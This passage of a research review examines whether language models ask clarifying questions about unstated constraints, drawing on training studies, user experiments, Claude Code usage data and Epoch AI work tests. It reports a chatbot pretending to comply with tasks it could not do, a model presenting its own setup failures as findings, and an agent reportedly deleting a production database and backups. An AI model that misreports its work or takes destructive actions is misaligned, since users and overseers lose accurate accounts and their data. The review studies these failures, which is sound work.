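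To find out which stage of training was responsible, the researchers trained Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, in two stages and tested ten saved versions from each. The model first learned to imitate example conversations (*supervised fine-tuning*), then learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies (*direct preference optimization*, or DPO). The researchers measured how often it made these remarks at the same points as a human supporter in conversations about emotional problems. Agreement showed no trend during fine-tuning. During DPO, it fell for all three kinds of remark, with correlations of −0.70 to −0.89 between agreement and the number of training steps.

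A possible reason is that questions in the preference data appeared less often in preferred replies (13.8 percent) than in rejected ones (18.4 percent). But these figures included every kind of question, and the rejected replies may have been worse in other ways.

Lower agreement with people also doesn't mean that a model asks fewer questions. Mistral hardly ever asked for clarification even before preference training. Clarifying questions made up 0.47 percent of its messages before the training and 0.93 percent after it, a difference well within the margin of error. The human supporters asked them in 3.05 percent of messages.

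Shaikh and colleagues found clearer declines in a set of Llama models trained on human feedback. The three kinds of remark became 12.1 percent less frequent on average after DPO, and 7.0 percent less frequent after another method of preference training. These models are all old, but the newer agents in AM-Bench also rarely asked about missing constraints.

### Labeling a question by what follows

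If labels are based only on the next message, an obvious remedy is to continue the conversation before labeling. Zhang, Knox and Choi did this for short factual questions, some of which have several correct answers depending on what the user means.

Suppose five people ask who won last year's football championship. Three mean American football and two mean soccer. A direct answer about American football satisfies three of the five, so it scores 0.6. If the model asks which sport they mean, a simulated version of each person replies and the model answers again. If it now gets all five right, the clarifying question scores 1 and becomes the preferred reply. If all five had meant the same sport, the clarifying question and the direct answer could both have scored 1, and ties go to the direct answer to discourage needless questions.

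The researchers applied this method to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they ranked the same candidate questions with an existing reward model trained on preferences between single replies. They measured results by F1, a score that is higher when a model finds more of the expected answers and gives fewer wrong ones. Labels based on the later answer raised F1 from 28.3 to 32.8 for Llama 2, from 30.9 to 36.5 for Llama 3 and from 29.5 to 33.9 for Gemma.

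This comparison is good evidence that looking ahead helps a model choose better questions, because only the labels differed. But the models asked a question every time, so the comparison can't show whether single-reply labels lead a model to answer when it should ask.

Another version of the system could choose between asking and answering. With Llama 2, its choices matched people's judgments of which questions were ambiguous 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent if it had asked equally often but at random. It did better at deciding to answer directly when the question was unambiguous and its answer was right (61.9 against 55.4 percent).

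The gains may also depend on an unusually helpful simulated user. Zhang and colleagues gave this user the expected answer and discarded replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still include hints. Asking raised scores even on unambiguous questions. Real users who ask factual questions usually don't know the answer, so they can't give such hints.

### Scoring a whole conversation

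Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this idea from factual questions to writing, programming and mathematics. For each candidate reply, a simulated user who knows the goal continues the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

R = task score − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity

The task score compares the final product with a reference, for example by running tests on the code. Length, weighted by λ, is the amount of text the user has to read and write. Another model rates interactivity, or how engaging the conversation is, from 0 to 1.

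In one case, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code immediately, but the code also removes punctuation and common words such as "the", which the user hadn't requested. The other reply asks about the user's requirements first. A judge that saw only these replies rated the code higher because it looked more complete. A test of correctness gave both replies zero, since neither contained correct code. But when the researchers simulated the next two or three turns, the question scored much higher than the immediate code because it led to code that passed every test.

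The table works through such a case with invented numbers.

| | Answer at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of the single reply | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Share of conversations ending in correct code | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Length penalty | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Interactivity | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Whole-conversation reward | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Asking the question scores 0.5 lower than answering when the judge sees only one reply, but 1.1 higher when the reward covers the whole conversation. Interactivity accounts for 0.4 of that 1.1 advantage. Suppose the request had been complete, so that both replies led to correct code 80 percent of the time. Asking would make the conversation slightly longer, but it could still score higher because it makes the conversation more interactive. This kind of reward can therefore encourage needless questions.

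Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward and compared it with the original model and with a version prompted to ask questions. One of the trained versions passed 13.0 percent of the programming tests, against 9.3 percent for the original and 11.0 percent for the prompted model. The corresponding figures for mathematics were 16.5, 11.0 and 12.5 percent. Interactivity rose much more, from 0.46 to 0.92 in document editing, but this rise is weaker evidence of improvement because the training rewarded interactivity directly.

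They also tested whether a model trained only on programming would carry the habit over to questions about a passage of text, some of them ambiguous. After training, the model asked for clarification on 52.8 percent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3 percent, but also on 27.7 percent of the clear ones, up from 9.6 percent. If asking needlessly is as bad as failing to ask, the trained model makes better choices overall only when more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous.

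In a study with 201 participants, people who used the system to write documents were 17.6 percent more satisfied than with the original model and spent 10.4 percent less time, despite the system's needless questions. They also finished faster than people using the prompted model, which one participant said "asked me the same questions over and over". But everyone had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, so a question was less of a burden than it would be in a quick request. The ratings also don't show whether the documents met requirements the writers had forgotten to mention.

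### Teaching a model to wait

A model that answers too early can perform worse for the rest of the conversation, even if the user later supplies everything it needs. Philippe Laban and colleagues named this effect "lost in conversation". In their tests of 15 models, performance was on average 39 percent lower when users revealed a task over several messages than when they gave the same information all at once. The models often filled in missing details and then stuck to those assumptions after the user gave the real details.

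In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to avoid this. They split school mathematics problems into pieces, starting with the question. A user might first ask how much more money a shopper needs to buy some shoes, then give the price of the shoes, and then the shopper's savings.

Training had two stages. In the first, the model imitated conversations in which the assistant doesn't answer until it has every fact. Early in a conversation, when the assistant can't tell what is missing, it says only that it needs more information. Later, it asks for a particular fact, and another model checks that the fact is missing and necessary. The final answers come mainly from the model's own correct solutions to the same problems when each was presented in one message.

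The second stage used the model as its own teacher, so it didn't need a stronger model. One copy received all the facts as a list in a single message. The other received them step by step in a conversation that included its own earlier replies. Training adjusted the second copy so that, once it had all the facts, its probabilities for each next word of the answer moved closer to the first copy's.

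The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Model | Facts in one message, before training | Facts spread out, before training | Facts spread out, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

The first training stage, which taught Llama 3.1 8B to hold back, accounted for less than half of the model's improvement and brought its accuracy to 55.6 percent. The second stage raised accuracy to 71.7 percent, partly by correcting the excessive reluctance to answer that the first had caused. When the second stage used prepared replies instead of the model's own, accuracy reached only 60.0 percent. Prompts and separate checks on whether the model was ready to answer, which did not change the model itself, gave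 no consistent benefit.

Even after receiving every fact, the models failed to attempt an answer in 5.0 to 22.2 percent of conversations before training and in 0.9 to 3.3 percent afterward, so they hadn't simply learned to avoid answering. On complete problems given in one message, accuracy changed by at most 4.4 percentage points for the four larger models, but the smallest model lost up to 7.6 points.

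The ability also carried over to writing database queries and calling software tools, after Chen and colleagues gave each model between 45 and 201 examples from the new field and trained it only on the final answers. When the facts were spread across several messages, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 31.4 to 62.0 percent on database queries and from 45.0 to 84.9 percent on tool calls. Part of this gain came from learning the required format. On tool calls, two of the trained models did better with the facts spread out than their original versions had with all the facts in one message, because the original versions had often broken the format rules.

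The gaps in these experiments are fairly easy to notice. A question about money that gives no amounts is obviously incomplete, like the AM-Bench tasks that had no goal. The simulated user also keeps supplying facts whatever the assistant says, so "Please go on" works as well as a precise question. In the email example, waiting wouldn't help, because the user thinks the request is complete and has nothing more to say.

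### Asking only when the answer helps

A good training signal should also discourage questions that don't help with the task. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive would help the agent choose, while asking which airline they prefer would reveal something about the user that doesn't affect the choice.

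CLEAT measures this difference by running the agent repeatedly from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal. In some runs it asks a particular question first, and in others it proceeds as it normally would. The value of question z at point h is

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

where Q is the average result after asking and V is the average result after proceeding. Suppose the agent books a suitable flight in half of its runs when it proceeds. If it always succeeds after asking about the arrival time, that question is worth 0.5. If it still succeeds half the time after asking about the airline, that question is worth nothing.

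The formula resembles the value of information in decision theory, but it measures how much the answer helps this particular agent. A question has no value to an agent that ignores the reply, as Qwen 3 Coder sometimes did in Ambig-SWE. A question can also lose its value as the agent improves. One vague instruction in CLEAT's tests was to write a script that averaged the data in a file, but it didn't name the column. The original model's script always used the first column. After training, the model wrote a script that let the user choose the column, so it no longer needed to ask.

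During training, a separate model lists up to six pieces of information that might be missing. The system usually tries asking about two of them. It runs the agent twice without a question, twice with the question that looks more promising and once with the other. A small model called the *controller* learns to predict the difference in results between asking and not asking, while the agent learns from how well each run went. The process then repeats with the improved agent. In use, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

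The main experiments used Qwen3-4B on ten sets of tasks. CLEAT had the highest average score on all ten, though it led by less than one point on two of them. One set, IN3, mixes vague instructions with complete ones to test whether the agent asks only when it should. The table compares CLEAT with the same model trained in other ways. *GRPO* rewards a run based on how much better it went than other runs on the same task.

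| Training | Right decision to ask or answer (%) | Missing details recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7 | 54.3 |
| GRPO | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| CollabLLM's method | 67.9 | 56.4 |
| Imitating examples | 77.5 | 63.2 |
| CLEAT | 84.0 | 67.6 |

CLEAT asked for clarification on 85.6 percent of the vague instructions and correctly chose whether to ask or answer on 83.95 percent of all instructions. Because its overall accuracy was lower than its accuracy on vague instructions, it must have done worse on complete ones, asking needlessly on more than 16 percent of them. If one in ten instructions was complete, it would have asked needlessly on about 31 percent of the complete ones.

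One reason may be that CLEAT subtracts a penalty for asking a question only if the test specifies one. Otherwise the controller doesn't account for the user's time, and it asks whenever it predicts even a tiny improvement. A developer could correct this by adding a penalty for each question.

One problem in AskMind, a set of problems with missing information, required finding a number t whose inverse in modular arithmetic is t + 2, but omitted the modulus. CLEAT asked for the modulus, learned that it was 23 and correctly answered 17. The GRPO version assumed a modulus and carried on.

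Even CLEAT resolved every missing point in only 34.9 percent of the AskMind tasks, although it answered 48.4 percent correctly. So in at least 13.5 percent of the tasks, the agent answered correctly without resolving every missing point. Some of those answers may have been sound inferences, and others lucky guesses.

CLEAT also did well on two kinds of task not used in its training. In one, a version of twenty questions, it scored 57.7 percent, compared with 49.1 for the untrained model and 54.9 for GRPO. This is useful evidence of transfer, but twenty questions makes it obvious that there is something to find out, while a request from a user who has forgotten about the pricing comments does not.

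The list of possible questions also limits what CLEAT can detect. In the email example, the controller could ask about the pricing comments only if the separate model had put them on the list. Huang and colleagues tested CLEAT only with simulated users and small models. On AskMind, CLEAT's lead over GRPO in correct answers shrank from 8.7 percentage points with the 4-billion-parameter model to 2.1 with an 8-billion-parameter one, so stronger models may gain less from it.

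### Did preference data cause the fault?

These experiments show that training can make a model ask better questions or wait for more information, but that success doesn't show that preference data caused the original problem. In *Found in Conversation*, much of the improvement came from imitating examples, and neither training stage used preference data.

There is moderate evidence that preference training makes the problem worse. In Shaikh's experiment, agreement with human supporters fell during preference training, and questions were less common in the preferred replies. CollabLLM tests more directly how many future turns a reward should cover. On document editing, Wu and colleagues compared rewards for the immediate reply with rewards that included one, two or three future turns. Including future turns improved the documents, shortened the conversations and made them more interactive.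 This supports the idea that single-reply rewards give questions too little credit.

Other results suggest this isn't the whole explanation. Mistral rarely asked for clarification even before preference training. In CLEAT's tests, GRPO rewarded the final outcome instead of a single reply, yet the model barely improved at deciding when to ask, possibly because an outcome reward also credits any useless questions in a successful run. CLEAT avoids crediting useless questions by checking how the agent would have done without them.

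The list of possible questions explains only part of CLEAT's advantage. GRPO with the same list and wording made the right decision on 70.0 percent of IN3 instructions. A version of CLEAT that compared asking with proceeding, but didn't favor promising questions during training, reached 79.0 percent. Comparing the question with what the agent would have done anyway may therefore matter more than looking further ahead, at least for this model and test.

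A stronger test of the original explanation would start with one model and one set of candidate replies, including both questions and answers. One group of annotators would choose the better immediate reply, and another would continue each conversation before choosing. The researchers would train a copy of the model on each set of labels, then count how often each copy guessed without asking and how often it asked needless questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi made a similar comparison of the two kinds of label, but only in models that always asked.

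### What developers ask for

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included the heading "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By 2025, the guideline had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The new wording explicitly allows an assistant to proceed while telling the user what it has assumed. Neither version instructs models to guess silently.

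In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also presents asking as a way to prevent harmful actions. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate".

Anthropic relies more on general judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company generally prefers good values and judgment to "strict rules and decision procedures". It wants its model Claude to find the best action even in situations that rules fail to anticipate. This approach suits decisions about whether to ask the user, which depend on the details of each case, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a particular silent guess broke Anthropic's guidance.

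A written rule is also no evidence that models follow it. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call OpenAI's document a "north star" and say that the company is still bringing its systems closer to it. They introduce tests that measure how well models comply.

The training experiments cover only part of what these rules require. Zhang, Knox and Choi's labels compare a question with a direct answer, and CLEAT compares asking with proceeding. Neither gives separate credit for an answer that states its assumption. CollabLLM's reward could give that credit indirectly, since a simulated user who reads the assumption can correct it in the next turn, but its interactivity score might still favor a question. Like a uniform penalty for wrong answers, the task scores treat most failures alike, whether the assistant wrote a faulty function or deleted files the user can't recover.

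## Studies of users and of assistants in real use

Researchers who train models to ask questions expect users' replies to improve the models' answers. But a question also affects the user. It might prompt them to think about what they need and check the answer more closely, or it might convince them that the assistant has understood and that they can check less. Experiments with simulated users can't show which happens.

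### How questions affect what people check

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 180 people. Each person used a chat assistant for three everyday decisions, such as renting an apartment or arranging a group dinner. Half of them received a recommendation immediately, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. The researchers had prepared every recommendation in advance, so they knew where the mistakes were.

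Each decision had three parts. For each part, an on-screen brief stated a firm requirement and left a preference open. In the smart lock decision, for example, the lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could choose whether to install it themselves. Of each participant's three recommendations, one met every requirement and the other two each broke one. Someone who wanted to install the lock themselves might receive a recommendation that allowed this but had a two-week delivery time.

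Participants then accepted the recommendation as it was, or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent reading a recommendation | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged (%) | 61 | 76 |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged (%) | 39 | 52 |
| Named the broken requirement in a request (%) | 38 | 30 |
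| Said afterward that they had noticed it (%) | 50 | 40 |

People who had answered questions accepted more of the incorrect recommendations, but also more of the correct ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 points with them. So the questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any recommendation, without clearly changing how well they told good ones from bad ones. The last two rows of the table suggest that people who had answered questions detected fewer mistakes, but neither difference was statistically significant. A larger study might confirm a modest effect.

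Some of the extra acceptance came from recommendations that suited participants' tastes better. Participants who weren't asked about their preferences received options that the researchers had picked at random, and they requested a different option for reasons of taste after 19 percent of recommendations, compared with 11 percent for participants who had answered questions. But a recommendation that suits someone's taste can still break a requirement, and the participants who had answered questions spent less time looking for such problems. They read even the correct recommendations faster, so having fewer mistakes to write about doesn't fully explain the time difference. They may have known the subject better by then because they had just thought about it.

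The drop in detection seems to have been limited to the subjects the assistant asked about. When the mistake was in a part covered by a question, participants accepted the recommendation 60 percent of the time and named the broken requirement 23 percent of the time. When the mistake was in the part that no question had covered, they accepted the recommendation 43 percent of the time and named the requirement 37 percent of the time, almost the same as the 38 percent for people who received no questions.

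Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may feel that a subject is settled once they have discussed it. Or they may see their own choice reflected in the recommendation and assume that the rest of that paragraph is right too. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the assistant always used the answers it received. It could help to add a third group, whose recommendations matched preferences they had given in an earlier survey but who were asked no questions by the assistant.

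Either explanation could apply to the email example. Suppose the assistant asks whether the vendor should get the whole thread or only the past month's messages, and the user chooses the past month. The assistant prepares a draft with those messages, one of which mentions the maximum price. The user sees that the dates are right and sends it. The question was only about dates, but answering it may have made the user feel that the assistant had taken care of what to include.

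Developers could easily miss this effect. Participants who had answered questions rated the assistant's understanding of their needs at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the others. They were also more satisfied and felt less need to double-check, but their answers to questions about trust did not differ significantly. A company that measured satisfaction would see only an improvement, and a survey of trust would probably not reveal that people were checking less.

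### Whether asking still pays

These results don't show that assistants should ask less, because the experiment fixed the number of mistakes. In ordinary use, a good question prevents some of them. Let e be the share of answers that break a constraint when the assistant doesn't ask, and e′ the share when it does. If users accept faulty answers at the rates in the table, they accept bad answers in 0.39e of cases without questions and 0.52e′ with them. Asking reduces this number when

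e′ < 0.75e

The questions have to prevent more than a quarter of the violations to make up for the drop in checking. In SWE-Clar, asking the client reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's failure rate by nearly half, from 94 to 51 percent. Comparing the two figures gives only a rough guide, because the simulated client had every requirement in writing and the threshold of a quarter comes from a different kind of task.

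A question about a preference may not prevent any violations. Knowing that someone wants to install their own lock, for example, doesn't affect whether it arrives by the deadline. A question about the deadline would have reminded participants of the requirement that the recommendation broke, and might have made them check it more carefully, but the experiment didn't include such questions. An assistant that can ask only one or two questions should ask about conditions that could make the result unusable, because those answers are more useful and because questions about minor matters may make the user less careful.

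The study is weaker evidence about unstated constraints, because participants could see all the broken requirements on the screen while they checked. A user who never wrote the constraint down has no list to compare the answer with. They might spot the problem immediately because they care about it, or never think of it, like the user who has forgotten the pricing comments. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error, which participants could find only by consulting the sources behind the recommendation. People may therefore miss more errors when they have to look elsewhere for the information they need to check an answer, although 21 people are too few for a reliable estimate.

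In 24 percent of the cases where participants later said they had noticed the broken requirement, they had left that part of the recommendation unchanged. The researchers had explained each mistake before asking whether participants had noticed it, so some may have claimed to notice more than they did. Others may have noticed and not cared, since they weren't actually buying a lock or renting an apartment. But reviewers of software specifications in Porter and Votta's experiments also dropped faults that one of them had already found.

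Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant could show which requirements it has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. They also suggest that it could check its own work more thoroughly on subjects it has asked about, where users are likely to check less. They didn't test either idea. The drop in reading time is a reason for caution about the first, because stating an assumption helps only users who read it. After asking questions, an assistant would do better to put an important assumption at the top of its answer than in the last paragraph.

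### How often a coding agent asks during real work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence of how often assistants ask questions in real use. It draws on data from the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

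Anthropic's more favorable figures don't conflict with AM-Bench, in which agents rarely asked about missing constraints. AM-Bench's designers knew that something was missing, but Anthropic counted questions without knowing which requests lacked something important, so its figures can't show how often Claude Code should have asked and didn't.

Suppose users make 1,000 requests that each leave out a controlling constraint the agent can't infer. The agent asks about 60 of them, and users interrupt another 30 when they see it going wrong. It guesses wrong on the other 910 and finishes them. The logs would show twice as many questions as interruptions, so the agent would seem to know its limits, even though 91 percent of the requests ended in a silent failure. The real proportion could be far lower, but we can't determine it by comparing questions with interruptions.

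When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so in 35 percent of cases to offer the user a choice between approaches, in 13 percent to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and in 11 percent to get approval or confirmation before acting. Offering a choice can reveal an unstated constraint if the options differ in a way that matters to the user. For example, a developer who has to pick between two databases may remember that the company allows only one of them.

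Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent, at 32 percent of interruptions. Some of these users must have realized partway through that the agent lacked a fact they had never mentioned. Others were correcting plain errors, and the category doesn't separate the two. Another 5 percent were to change the requirements. These users may have changed their minds, or they may have had the requirement all along and only thought of it when they saw the work. Neither figure includes users who discovered a problem after the agent had finished.

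Experienced users also supervised the agent differently from new ones. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for signs of trouble. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up earlier, and they may take on harder tasks.

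Watching an agent for mistakes works best when a mistake takes time to develop. A user can stop an agent that has begun rewriting the wrong files, but forwarding an email takes a single step, so the vendor has the pricing comments by the time the user notices them. To prevent this, the user would have to approve the email before the agent sends it, and see the text of the thread as well as the recipient's name.

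To study other kinds of agent, Anthropic examined 998,481 actions on its public interface, which other developers use to build agents on its models. It estimated that 73 percent of the actions had a person involved in some way and that 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The company doesn't report how many of these did damage or broke a constraint. The researchers could see what an agent tried to do but often not whether it had any effect in the real world, so some of the actions may have been part of a simulation.

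An account of a single accident can show the damage in more detail, but it is evidence about unstated constraints only if it includes the agent's instructions. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which an agent reportedly deleted a company's production database and backups. If nobody had told the agent to leave them alone, it missed a constraint that it could probably have inferred. Otherwise, it disobeyed an instruction, and teaching it to infer or ask more might not have prevented the damage.

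Anthropic was studying its own product, used Claude to classify the data, and couldn't inspect the underlying sessions by hand because of its privacy rules. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The company has an interest in showing that its agent stops when it should, although it acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. It also says that the product's Plan Mode may affect how often the agent asks. This fits the benchmark results in which the same model asked far more often in one harness than in another.

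### What a conversation log can't show

Public collections of chats avoid the problem of a company studying itself. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) used WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. They looked for users who expected the chatbot to do something it couldn't, such as open a web page. WildChat's settings are public, so the researchers knew the chatbot couldn't access the web or run code.

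A language model screened 11,429 chatbot conversations about the programming language Python and flagged 754. Researchers checked each flagged conversation and found 450 in which the user seemed to expect a capability that the chatbot lacked. The chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of these 450, and in other cases it answered with some qualification or pretended to comply. Among the most common misunderstandings, it refused least often where a false answer was easiest to make up.

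In these conversations, both the user and the chatbot left something unsaid. A user who pastes a link to a manual and asks how to use a function assumes the chatbot will read the manual. If the chatbot answers from memory, its answer may be out of date, and the user will trust it too much because they think it comes from the official manual. If the chatbot also claims to have read the page, that is false success. If it only gives the answer and the function has changed since its training, this is closer to false completeness, because the answer rests on an undisclosed guess that the old information still applies.

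We can infer little about current assistants from the frequency of these errors, because the chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 without tools, and many assistants can now open links and run code. The study also shows that researchers can learn only so much from logs. The team had earlier tried to identify a wider range of misunderstandings, but they often disagreed about what users had meant. For example, they couldn't agree whether someone who asked if a program "works" expected the chatbot to run it. Their agreement score was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They dropped such categories and kept eight kinds of misunderstanding that were easier to see in the text. Even then, they couldn't rule out that some users were only testing what the chatbot could do.

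Unstated constraints are even harder to find this way, because the conversation may contain no evidence of them, whereas a pasted link is evidence of what the user expected. Suppose two people ask an assistant to summarize a report for a client, thank it and leave. One summary is fine, and the other includes a figure that the client must not see. A researcher who reads both conversations can't tell which summary has the problem. Some users would reveal such failures by complaining, but only if they discovered the problem and returned to the same chat.

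Researchers could learn more by asking users a week later whether they could use the output and what they had to change. This would reveal constraints that came to light only when the user showed the work to a manager or sent it to a client, which conversation logs usually leave out. It would still miss problems that nobody had discovered.

### Work judged by an employer's standards

Another approach is to give models real work and have experts grade the result. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, published two tests of this kind in October and November 2026. The graders knew what their own organization expected, so they could recognize when work failed to meet standards an outsider might not know about.

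In the October test, six models attempted 11 tasks from the group's regular work, such as designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the grading criteria on average. They write that if a person had submitted any of this work, the group would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

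An average score like this doesn't show how many failures involved a controlling constraint. With 20 criteria, a report with an untidy heading and a report that reveals a confidential figure could both score 95 percent. Graders could separate these cases by marking in advance which criteria a report must meet to be usable.

The scores also combine failures caused by unstated standards with failures caused by lack of skill. One way to separate them is to consider whether an extra sentence stating the standard would have prevented the failure. If so, the agent lacked information or failed to look for it, and if not, it lacked the skill to do the work.

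In the October test, Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart crowded with too much information, while a designer at Epoch made a clean and simple one for the same task. Fable may have failed to infer from the examples that Epoch wants simple charts, in which case it missed a standard it could have discovered. Or it may have recognized the style but been unable to reproduce it. The researchers could find out by adding an instruction to show only the main comparison and seeing whether the chart improved.

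Another failure was mainly one of skill. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A new employee could see the problem without knowing the organization's habits, because any experimenter should check whether blank results come from the setup.

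But this failure also resembles false completeness. Astra's conclusion depended on the assumption that a blank answer meant the model couldn't solve the problem, and a manager who read only the conclusion could have mistaken it for a discovery. The car wash question also tests knowledge that nobody should need to spell out, so failing to infer a constraint is partly a failure of skill. The distinction between missing a constraint and lacking skill is clearest for house rules and personal preferences, which even a skilled newcomer has to look up or ask about.

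*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for the group's employees, including the two that ranked highest on the group's own AI capabilities index. A model can therefore lead that index and still fall short of a particular employer's standard. The result alone doesn't show whether the models lacked skill or missed unstated standards.

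Neither test estimates how often an assistant misleads its user. Epoch's staff knew what good work looked like and graded the assistants' work closely, so they noticed faults that a customer might miss. The tasks also came from one organization, whose preferences about charts and research may be unusual.

The October test was also harsher than a real job in that the models had to work alone. A new employee who wasn't sure how much detail to put in a chart could show a colleague a draft. If the group repeated the tasks with someone available to answer questions, it could see which failures disappeared. It could then compare those runs with others in which the instructions stated every standard from the start, to see how much the models had failed to ask about.
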